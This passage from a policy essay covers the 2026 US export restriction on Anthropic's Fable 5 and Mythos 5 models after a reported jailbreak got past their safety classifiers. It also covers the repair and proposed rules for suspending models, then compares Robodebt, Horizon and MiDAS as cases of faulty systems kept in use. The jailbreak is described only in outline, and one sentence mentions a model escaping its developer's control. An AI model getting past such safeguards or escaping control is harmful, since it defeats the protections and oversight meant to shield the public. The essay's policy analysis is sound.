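Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accused the administration of bypassing its own framework in favour of "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The letter imposed a licence requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the order but probably didn't breach its terms. The order's licensing clause limits only what its own section authorises, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold by law.

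The framework could not have handled the case. It did not exist when Fable 5 launched, and it covers the period before release. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before it launched. The order contains no procedure for weaknesses found after a model's public release.

### Repair and return

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and other executives negotiated with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his colleagues. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that their work had "yielded significant progress" and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). This first group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government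 could vet its users one by one, which nobody could do for Fable 5.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

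Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so they can test both before release. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new defences for testing. It will assign staff and computing power to joint research, and it will work with other developers towards a voluntary security standard.

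Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. No such scale existed in June, so the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how severe the Amazon finding was.

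### Was the model faulty enough to withdraw?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It later ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones could find those vulnerabilities too. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce such code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

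The two sides could disagree about the same demonstration partly because of how Anthropic sets its classifiers. It deliberately makes them block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous, which Anthropic says is what happened. An official who saw a model do something its maker had meant to block could still reasonably have been alarmed, particularly as Anthropic had spent months warning about what Mythos models could do.

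This reflects a disagreement about when a government should restrict a model at all. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. Under the first, restriction is warranted if the model gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. If Anthropic's comparisons are accurate, Fable 5's weakness did not meet that standard. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough. Hoefer takes the second standard seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. But that standard would justify restricting nearly every frontier model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills.

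The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself, which is a serious limitation. Some outside specialists agreed with Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings regarded them as ordinary defensive work. Hoefer also mentions a report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If the report is true, a ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to that fear than as a response to a jailbreak.

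Critics of the order included people on both sides of the argument over AI regulation. Cybersecurity experts complained in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, objected to making such decisions impulsively. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, accused the order's defenders, among them Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, of intellectual dishonesty because they had attacked President Biden's attempts to regulate AI. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and many observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Christakis was more sympathetic, allowing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern.

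Anthropic's complaint was about the process. The company did not deny that governments should have such a power. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

### What a settled procedure would have changed

Stopping Fable 5 took hours. The controls then lasted 18 days while Anthropic and the government worked out what was wrong and how to fix it.

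Detection worked well enough, since an outside company found a weakness that remained after thousands of hours of testing, but the finding was reported badly. It went from one chief executive to a cabinet minister, and Anthropic was still inferring which report had prompted the letter when it shut the models down. In 2025, OpenAI knew which flaws it had to fix in ChatGPT Agent and fixed them within a business day, although they may also have been easier to repair.

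The government authorised the shutdown quickly, without telling Anthropic what it had to fix to get the order lifted. With an equivalent of the FAA's airworthiness directive, Anthropic's engineers would have known on the first evening what to fix. They would still have needed time to train and test a classifier, and it is unclear how much of the 18 days went on engineering and how much on negotiation. Distributing the fix was easy because Anthropic serves the model from computers it controls or rents. The government had competent testers to verify the fix, but the public learned their verdict from Anthropic, the company they were checking.

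Rasser, who works at a technology and security think tank, proposes a statutory agency to handle such cases. After a credible report of an acute threat, the agency would spend up to 72 hours checking the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish or file a written finding within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Remedies would match the severity of the fault, so a narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, while a more serious one might justify restricting access.

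Under such rules, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online during the repair if the agency had accepted Anthropic's description of the fault. If the agency had accepted Sacks's description, the model would have been taken offline, perhaps three days later than it was. That delay would matter if an attacker already knew the method. The graded remedies work only if someone competent decides which one applies, and Rasser would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had roughly 30 staff. A procedure also doesn't guarantee a good choice, since the FAA had one in 2018 and chose a remedy that was too weak.

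In April 2026, Rost wrote that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a deployment. Two months later, the Commerce Department effectively compelled one to do so in an afternoon. Rost's claim still holds in a narrower form, because the department's authority is contested and its letter restricted only foreigners. A developer that could verify nationality might have complied and kept serving Americans. The export rules also exempt software already widely published, so the same method may not work on a model that anyone can download.

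### Procedures since June

The episode quickly affected other developers. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing system. That seems a fair description of the incentives, because developers can decline a request but now know that Commerce may send a letter the same day.

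The White House finished its review framework by the August deadline but kept it secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. A secret procedure may help the officials and companies who have read it, but customers can't plan around it and outsiders can't check whether the government applies it evenly.

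The government's testing centre has meanwhile become less stable. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this change might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that political staff will soften its findings.

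On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising internal controls and outside audits. They have since agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These measures may catch faults earlier, but a voluntary accord gives nobody the legal power to withdraw a model.

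*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress is considering several bills and that outside groups are still asking it to create such a power. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could halt one (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The judge could do so only if the model was foreseeably about to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control. Nothing the government made public in June came close to meeting that standard. The draft would have prevented the letter to Anthropic, but it would also leave the government unable to suspend a model with serious faults that fell short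 of catastrophe.

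## Why do institutions keep using systems they have reason to think are faulty?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the government's letter, but public bodies have sometimes taken years to stop using software that their own lawyers, staff or auditors had warned them about. Economists and political scientists have described four mechanisms that could cause such delays. Increasing returns make an existing choice more attractive the longer people stay with it. Veto players can block a change that others want. Friction holds back small changes until enough pressure builds up to force a large one. In policy drift, a rule stays fixed while its effects change.

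Three public systems are useful test cases because courts, auditors and public inquiries later worked out much of what officials had known and when. Australia's Robodebt billed welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, the British Post Office's Horizon kept the accounts of its branches, and Michigan's MiDAS checked unemployment claims for fraud. All three were conventional software that followed rules written by people, rather than learned models like GPT-4o or Fable 5.

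### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a worse technology can win and then stay in place. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines cars arriving on an island with no rule about which side to drive on. Drivers choose freely at first, but once one side happens to get well ahead, everyone else has a strong reason to join it, whether or not it is the better side. Paying a few drivers a little to switch would then not change which side the island drives on.

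In his main model, two groups of buyers choose one after another between technologies A and B. The first group naturally prefers A and the second prefers B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer in the first group values A at 10 and B at 8, and adds 0.5 for every earlier adopter of the technology. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, this buyer will choose B when

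$$8 + 0.5\,n_B > 10 + 0.5\,n_A,$$

or in other words when B is more than four adopters ahead. Both groups then choose B, and its lead can only grow. Whether A or B gets that far ahead first depends on the order in which the buyers happen to arrive. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that an economy can become locked in to an inefficient technology this way, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not get it out.

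Arthur's buyers choose only once, whereas a public body can decide every year whether to keep its software. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies the idea to institutions by examining how an arrangement becomes harder to leave over time. He takes four causes from Arthur. An alternative is expensive to set up, people have learned to work with what they have, they benefit from using the same arrangement as everyone around them, and they plan on the assumption that it will last. A benefits agency with a large computer system is likely to face all four.

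The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have a strong reply to this sort of argument. If an alternative would be better in the long run, someone can profit by paying for the switch, so markets should rarely stay stuck with a bad choice that someone could have foreseen and avoided. Pierson answers that governments face much weaker pressure of this kind. Someone wrongly accused by a benefits agency can't take the claim to a competing agency. A minister who replaces a computer system pays for it now, but the benefits arrive under a successor. Pierson cites David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010".

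Pierson allows for an exception, since governments can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. He thinks this works best when switching is easy for each party and the main difficulty is getting everyone to do it together. So increasing returns should make a large computer system hard to replace, but they give much less reason to keep using it for a particular harmful purpose.

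### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a change can be made. Tsebelis (1995) argues in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart. Change also becomes less likely when the members of each collective veto player, such as a party or a legislative chamber, agree more closely among themselves.

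Suppose a rule sets how readily a developer must suspend an AI system after someone reports a fault, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (at the first complaint). The regulator wants 8 and the developer wants 3. Both must agree to any change, and each accepts a new rule only if it is closer to their preferred number than the current rule is.

If the current rule is 5, the regulator will accept only a higher number and the developer only a lower one, so nothing changes. The same is true of any current rule from 3 to 8. A rule of 4 and a rule of 7 would be equally durable, even though they would affect the public very differently.

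If the current rule is 1, the developer will accept anything between 1 and 5, since all those rules are less than two points from 3. The regulator will accept anything above 1, so both will accept any rule between 1 and 5. This range is called the winset, and *Veto players in presidential regimes* explains that a larger winset makes change more likely.

A third party, perhaps a ministry that buys the system, might also have to agree. If it wants 2, it will accept only rules between 1 and 3, so the winset shrinks to that range. The regulator could still get an improvement, but a smaller one. A fourth party that wants 6 would not shrink the winset further, because it would accept every rule that the other three accept. In general, an extra veto player makes the winset smaller or leaves it the same (adambrown.info, notes on Tsebelis's 2002 book).

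The example treats everyone's aims as fixed, but a serious accident might persuade the developer to want 6. If the current rule is 5, the developer and the regulator would then both accept any rule between 5 and 7. The two had been deadlocked, but they could now agree without any change in their legal powers.

The effect of veto players also depends on what happens when they disagree. Each additional one makes correction harder if a system keeps running until they all agree to stop it, but easier if the system may run only while they all agree. Tsebelis finds in *Veto Players* that policy is more stable when there are more veto players or their preferences are further apart. That stability could equally protect a safety rule from a developer who wants to weaken it.

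### Friction

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments receive far more information about problems than they can deal with, and that procedures make it hard to act on any of it. Officials tend to do little about a problem until the signals become too strong to ignore, and then may do a great deal at once. Jones and Baumgartner compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates still while the strain between them grows.

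Jones and Baumgartner's main evidence comes from yearly changes in categories of US federal spending since the Second World War. If officials had responded to each problem in proportion, most changes should have roughly followed a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner found more very small and very large changes than such a curve predicts, and fewer moderate ones.

An agency that lets more problems build up before acting leaves the public with more uncorrected problems on average, even if it eventually corrects just as many. Suppose that problems accumulate at one a month, and an agency clears the whole backlog whenever it reaches a threshold $C$. The average backlog is then $C/2$. An agency with a threshold of 3 makes a correction every three months and has an average backlog of 1.5. An agency with a threshold of 24 makes a correction every two years and has an average backlog of 12, which is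 eight times as large.

Friction is too easy an explanation, because almost any long delay followed by a sudden change seems to fit it afterwards. The explanation is more convincing when officials act suddenly without having learned anything new about the fault, as happened in Britain in 2024.

### Policy drift

Jacob Hacker, another political scientist, uses "drift" to mean a change in what a policy does without much change in the policy itself (*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, 2004). Most American public welfare programmes survived the attacks on them from the 1970s onwards, but they covered a declining share of the risks that people faced. For instance, private health insurance became more expensive and fewer low-paid workers had it. Reformers tried to extend coverage in the early 1990s, but their opponents defeated the plan, and many people were left with less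 protection even though no law had taken it away.

Hacker emphasises that drift is often deliberate. Someone who dislikes a programme may find it easier to block an update than to seek repeal. In *Layering and Drift*, a discussion of Hacker's work, Farrell (2005) notes that the American system has so many veto points that abolishing a programme is extremely difficult. The same veto points can prevent updates. Drift may also happen because nobody is paying attention. Rules about computers are obvious candidates for this, since computers change much faster than law.

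### Robodebt

Robodebt began with a real administrative problem. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office's records mostly show earnings over a year or a period of employment. The Department of Human Services compared those records with the earnings people had reported. If they did not match and the person could not supply old payslips, the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and calculated a debt from the result.

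For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and then claim benefits for the next 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the income is A$1,000 per fortnight, so the calculation wrongly shows A$13,000 of undeclared earnings during the months on benefits.

Staff had used averaging before, mostly to flag cases for checking, and had usually then asked employers for pay records. The new scheme left people on benefits to disprove the debt. According to a summary from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department pursued payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to find payslips that were at least five years old.

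In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that using averaging in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The scheme started anyway in July 2015, after ministers had counted the expected recoveries in the budget. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Royal Commission heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

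The tribunal rulings began in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that an averaged figure did not prove that a person owed anything. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite many such rulings and several inquiries by oversight agencies.

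The department could lose these cases without changing the scheme because each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with similar debts seldom heard about them. The department did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public. Oversight bodies did not make up for this. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the Commission's report made damning comments about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

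Two women took the matter to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. After the first, Madeleine Masterton, sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The second, Deanna Amato, also had her debt cancelled, but her case continued because she wanted interest on the tax refund the government had taken to pay it. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court cases, advised that the practice was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone on 19 November 2019. Eight days later it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared her debt invalid.

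By then, almost five years had passed since the lawyers' advice and more than two and a half since Carney's first ruling. Counts of the people affected differ because they cover different groups. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion and the number of people billed at more than 400,000, some of whom never paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

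The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she had expected to discover how such a "patently unreliable methodology" could become government policy. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public, including how little interest anyone had taken in whether it was legal.

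### Horizon

From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, a system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm, in its branches. Independent shopkeepers called sub-postmasters run most of these branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for it, but some of these shortfalls were not real. In England and Wales, the Post Office could also prosecute sub-postmasters without going through the police or the state prosecution service.

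The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Many more lost money or their businesses, and by mid-2025 around 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the ordeal "disastrous" and says some people died before receiving compensation.

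A change in the rules of evidence helped the Post Office win its prosecutions. Until April 2000, English prosecutors using a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement because it had become hard to satisfy for complex systems, and Parliament passed a law to do so in 1999. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. The change took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

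The presumption is reasonable for a breathalyser or a shop till. A defendant who disputes the reading can point to something specific, and others can test a similar machine. A sub-postmaster saw only a shortfall on a screen, while Fujitsu held the error logs that might explain it. Seema Misra, who was jailed in 2010 while pregnant, had repeatedly asked for such records before her trial. The presumption would be harder still to rebut for a learned model, because even its developer may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

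People at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew more about Horizon's faults than the courts did. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, writes in its *Introduction* that he is satisfied that some employees of both companies knew that the second version of Horizon, introduced in 2010, could show false gains and losses. He also found that a number of senior Post Office staff knew or should have known that the original version could make mistakes. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he says the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was accurate.

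Sub-postmasters complained from the start, so it is hard to identify the first credible warning. A fairly conservative choice is the report of Jason Coyne, a computer expert whom both sides appointed in a civil case over a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire. By early 2004 he had concluded from the branch's calls to the helpline that most of the problems came from the system. The Post Office disputed his opinion and then settled the case, so no court ruled on it.

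The Post Office had a second chance in July 2013, when the barrister Simon Clarke advised it that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence it had relied on at trials had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Over the next two years it largely stopped bringing Horizon prosecutions. But it did not tell people already convicted about Clarke's advice, and it kept insisting in public that the system was sound.

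Eventually 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued as a group. Coyne gave evidence again, this time for the claimants. In December 2019, nearly 16 years after Coyne's first opinion, the High Court found that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust. Mr Justice Fraser described the Post Office's refusal to accept the problem as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

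Even then, correction came slowly. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but by the end of 2023 courts had overturned fewer than 100 of more than 900. In the first week of January 2024, ITV broadcast a drama about Bates's campaign. Within days the government promised a law to clear everyone at once, and Parliament passed it in May. Many more voters now knew about Horizon, though officials had learned almost nothing new from the drama. Jones and Baumgartner describe this kind of sudden response to attention. Some judges and lawyers worried that the law might also clear people who had stolen money, but the alternative was to leave hundreds of innocent people waiting for individual appeals.

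### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. If the claimant answered unsatisfactorily or did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without a staff member reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work. State law allowed penalties of four times the disputed amount.

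MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided some cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in that time. When the agency first reviewed a group of these cases, it found that 20,965 of 22,427, or 93 per cent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

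The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the agency's final review, which covered all the cases from October 2013 to August 2015, involving 49,910 people. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 unappealed fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44 per cent of another 22,589 that had gone from the computer to a human investigator, bringing the total to about 44,000 reversals.

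People had looked at the cases behind the second figure, and nearly half the findings were still wrong, so adding a human check may not solve the problem. The second figure may be lower partly because investigators received different kinds of cases, so we can't treat the gap between the two figures as the benefit of having a person involved.

One cause closely resembled Robodebt's. In an earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said that 72 per cent of the reversals up to then involved averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make it appear that the person had worked in weeks when they had not. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency also maintained that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. If so, the error rates measure wrongful accusations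 of fraud, and the rate of wrongly calculated overpayments would be lower.

Appeals should have revealed the fault early. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud accusation upheld. But few people appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, while nobody had appealed in 62,784 others. The auditor also found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so many could not appeal in time.

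It isn't clear when the agency first had a credible warning, but it had one by April 2015, when a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued it in federal court. A local television station, FOX 17 (2016), also ran reports about innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions four months after the lawsuit began. It finished reviewing the old cases two years later, under pressure from auditors, journalists and Representative Sander Levin, and then began refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that wrongly accused claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

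| System | People affected | First credible warning | Correction | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | More than 400,000 billed, of whom 381,000 paid | December 2014: legal advice | November 2019, after almost 5 years | A Federal Court case and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| Horizon | About 1,000 prosecuted; around 10,000 eligible for compensation | Early 2004: expert's opinion | December 2019, after nearly 16 years | A High Court case by 555 claimants |
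| MiDAS | 49,910 accused | April 2015 at the latest: federal lawsuit | August 2015 for new cases, after 4 months; August 2017 for old ones | The lawsuit, then federal officials, auditors and the press |

### How well do the mechanisms explain the delays?

Increasing returns explain why two of these computer systems lasted so long. MiDAS was still in use years after the agency admitted its errors. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had chosen the consultancy Deloitte to replace it for $78 million, and that the replacement would take two years to put into operation. The Post Office introduced its third version of Horizon in 2017 and was still using it when the inquiry published its first volume in 2025. In that volume, Williams says his initial assumption that this version was more reliable may not be entirely justified.

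But neither organisation had to replace its software to stop the worst harm. Michigan kept MiDAS but assigned trained staff to decide whether someone had committed fraud. The Post Office kept Horizon but could at any time have stopped prosecuting people on its evidence. Australia ended income averaging with an instruction to staff. Switching software can be technically difficult, as it is for some AI systems once other software depends on them, but that difficulty can't explain delays in taking such simple steps.

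Admitting a fault also became harder over time, because every new prosecution based on Horizon could add a conviction that the Post Office would then have to reopen. Convictions also made the system look more reliable. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and each plea seemed to confirm that the missing money was real. Pierson describes a similar process, in which people in complicated situations absorb information that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest. Increasing returns probably did the most damage in this way, and would have done so even if replacing Horizon had cost nothing.

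Veto players explain these cases less well. The agencies in Australia and Michigan could have stopped on their own authority, and the Post Office could have stopped its own prosecutions. Too few people outside them had the power to make them stop. A tribunal could cancel one debt, but neither it nor the people who received the bills could veto the next 100,000. Requiring an independent body's agreement before each scheme could continue would have added a veto player and probably shortened the delay. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX in 2018 and did not use it, so giving a second body the same power would not have guaranteed a correction.

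Drift best explains the rule on computer evidence. Lawmakers in 1999 were thinking of computers whose errors would usually be obvious. Over the following years, the presumption came to protect a large networked system that a defendant had no means of examining, although nobody amended the rule for that purpose. The Ministry of Justice did not ask for evidence on whether to change the rule until January 2025.

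### Were these failures of honesty?

The most serious objection to these explanations is that they make misconduct sound like an automatic process. Officials in Canberra continued their scheme after receiving advice that it was unlawful. The Post Office hid its barrister's advice from people who had been to prison. Its present chair, Nigel Railton, said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm (Post Office, 2025). On this view, we should want honest officials who obey the law, and the stability of their institutions is irrelevant.

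Much of this is right, particularly about Horizon. A newer organisation with more flexible rules could have concealed evidence just as effectively. The mechanisms are also no excuse, since an official who stands to lose a lot by admitting an error can still admit it.

Dishonesty explains why someone might hide a fault, but not why hiding it worked for so long. The department behind Robodebt could keep its losses quiet because the tribunal's first-level decisions were private and bound nobody else. The Post Office could rely on a legal presumption that left defendants to find evidence in its supplier's files. Neither of these settled legal arrangements required anyone to lie. Dishonesty explains MiDAS least well. Some of the evidence against it came from the agency's own appeal results, and wrongful findings piled up largely because people had not received proper notice and nobody had to read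 the cases.

A stronger objection to blaming stability is that all three schemes had removed an older check. Australian staff used to ask employers for pay records, human staff in Michigan decided who had committed fraud, and English prosecutors had to show that their computers worked. If those practices had lasted, far fewer people would have suffered. The changes introduced the faults, and the new arrangements then became settled too. Robodebt and MiDAS became settled quickly, so an institution does not need to be old to be hard to correct.

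Much of the correction came from courts, which are among the most settled institutions in any of these countries. They could order a government department or a company to produce documents it wanted to withhold. Judges did not depend on these organisations for money or promotion, and the organisations had to comply with rulings against them. By contrast, the Australian oversight agencies examined Robodebt while it was running but failed to stop it. Michigan's auditors also had no power to make the agency change. The state published at least five critical audits of the agency between 2011 and January 2017, according to the Associated Press (2017), although the latest was about collecting money from employers.

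The same courts had convicted the sub-postmasters, and they followed established procedure both when they accepted Horizon's figures and when they later quashed the convictions. Before the courts could correct the error, someone had to bring them better evidence and pay for the case. Bates's group won a settlement of £57.75 million in 2019, but most of it went to lawyers and to the investors who had financed the claim. Amato needed a publicly funded legal service, and her case also depended on the government's failure to settle a dispute over interest. If the government had paid her the interest as soon as she sued, the court might never have ruled on income averaging in her case.

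## How do users and connected software make a model harder to change?

Australia and Michigan could end the worst harm from Robodebt and MiDAS without replacing the software, because the harm came from one way of using it. But when the fault is in a model's own answers, fixing it changes what every user and connected program receives. Some people will have adapted their work or their programs to the old answers, including the faults, so they have a reason to want the system to stay as it is, even if none of them would defend the fault.

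### When a repair breaks other software

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, describes how connected programs make a model harder to change. It uses the programmers' term "technical debt", which means shortcuts that save time now but require more maintenance later. One such shortcut is for a team that needs something slightly different from an existing model to train a small second model that adjusts the first one's output. Another team may then adjust the adjusted output, which creates a correction cascade. The paper also warns of undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge because nothing restricts access to the output.

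Suppose a bank's fraud model scores every payment from 0 to 100, but scores overseas payments 10 points too high. The card team notices and, instead of asking for a repair, subtracts 10 from each overseas score. The transfers team finds the adjusted scores in a shared file and, without telling anyone, starts blocking any payment that scores above 50. The model then gives a 65 to a suspicious overseas payment that should score 55. The card team's program lowers the score to 55, and the transfers team's program blocks the payment.

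Now the model's owner repairs the original fault, and the same payment correctly scores 55. The card team's program still subtracts 10, so the score falls to 45 and the payment goes through. The owner's tests show a more accurate model while the bank's fraud losses rise. The quickest way to stop the losses is to bring back the old model, including its fault. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls this an improvement deadlock, in which making one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. All three teams would have to change their programs together to escape it, and the owner can't arrange that because it doesn't know one of the teams exists.

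Companies that use language models sometimes write prompts to counter a model's habits. For example, if a model agrees with everything, a company may instruct it to criticise every proposal harshly. Once the developer has trained the model to stop agreeing with everything, the same instruction could make it reject good proposals.

### Compatibility between versions

People also adjust to a model's errors. A doctor who has used a prediction program for a year may have learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. If an update makes the program more accurate overall but worse on the elderly, she will trust it in exactly the wrong cases. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

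$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 930, but the new one fails on 40 cases the old one got right. The new model keeps 860 of the old model's 900 successes, so its score is 860/900, or 95.6 per cent. It also gets right 70 of the 100 cases the old model got wrong, which brings its total to 930. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but 40 of the new model's 70 errors are in cases where users had good reason to trust it.

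Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with a game played by paid online workers. An AI assistant judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. The worker could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer alone for no reward. The assistant was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn when the assistant failed, for instance on blue squares.

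Halfway through, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Some workers got a version that failed only on some of the cases it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. Others got a version that failed on objects it had previously judged correctly, and they scored worse than workers whose assistant had not improved.

Performance settled again after the disruption, as workers learned the new pattern. But workers in the game saw immediately whether each answer was right. Relearning could take much longer outside the game, because a doctor may not find out for weeks that a prediction was wrong, and a judge who relies on a risk score may not find out for years.

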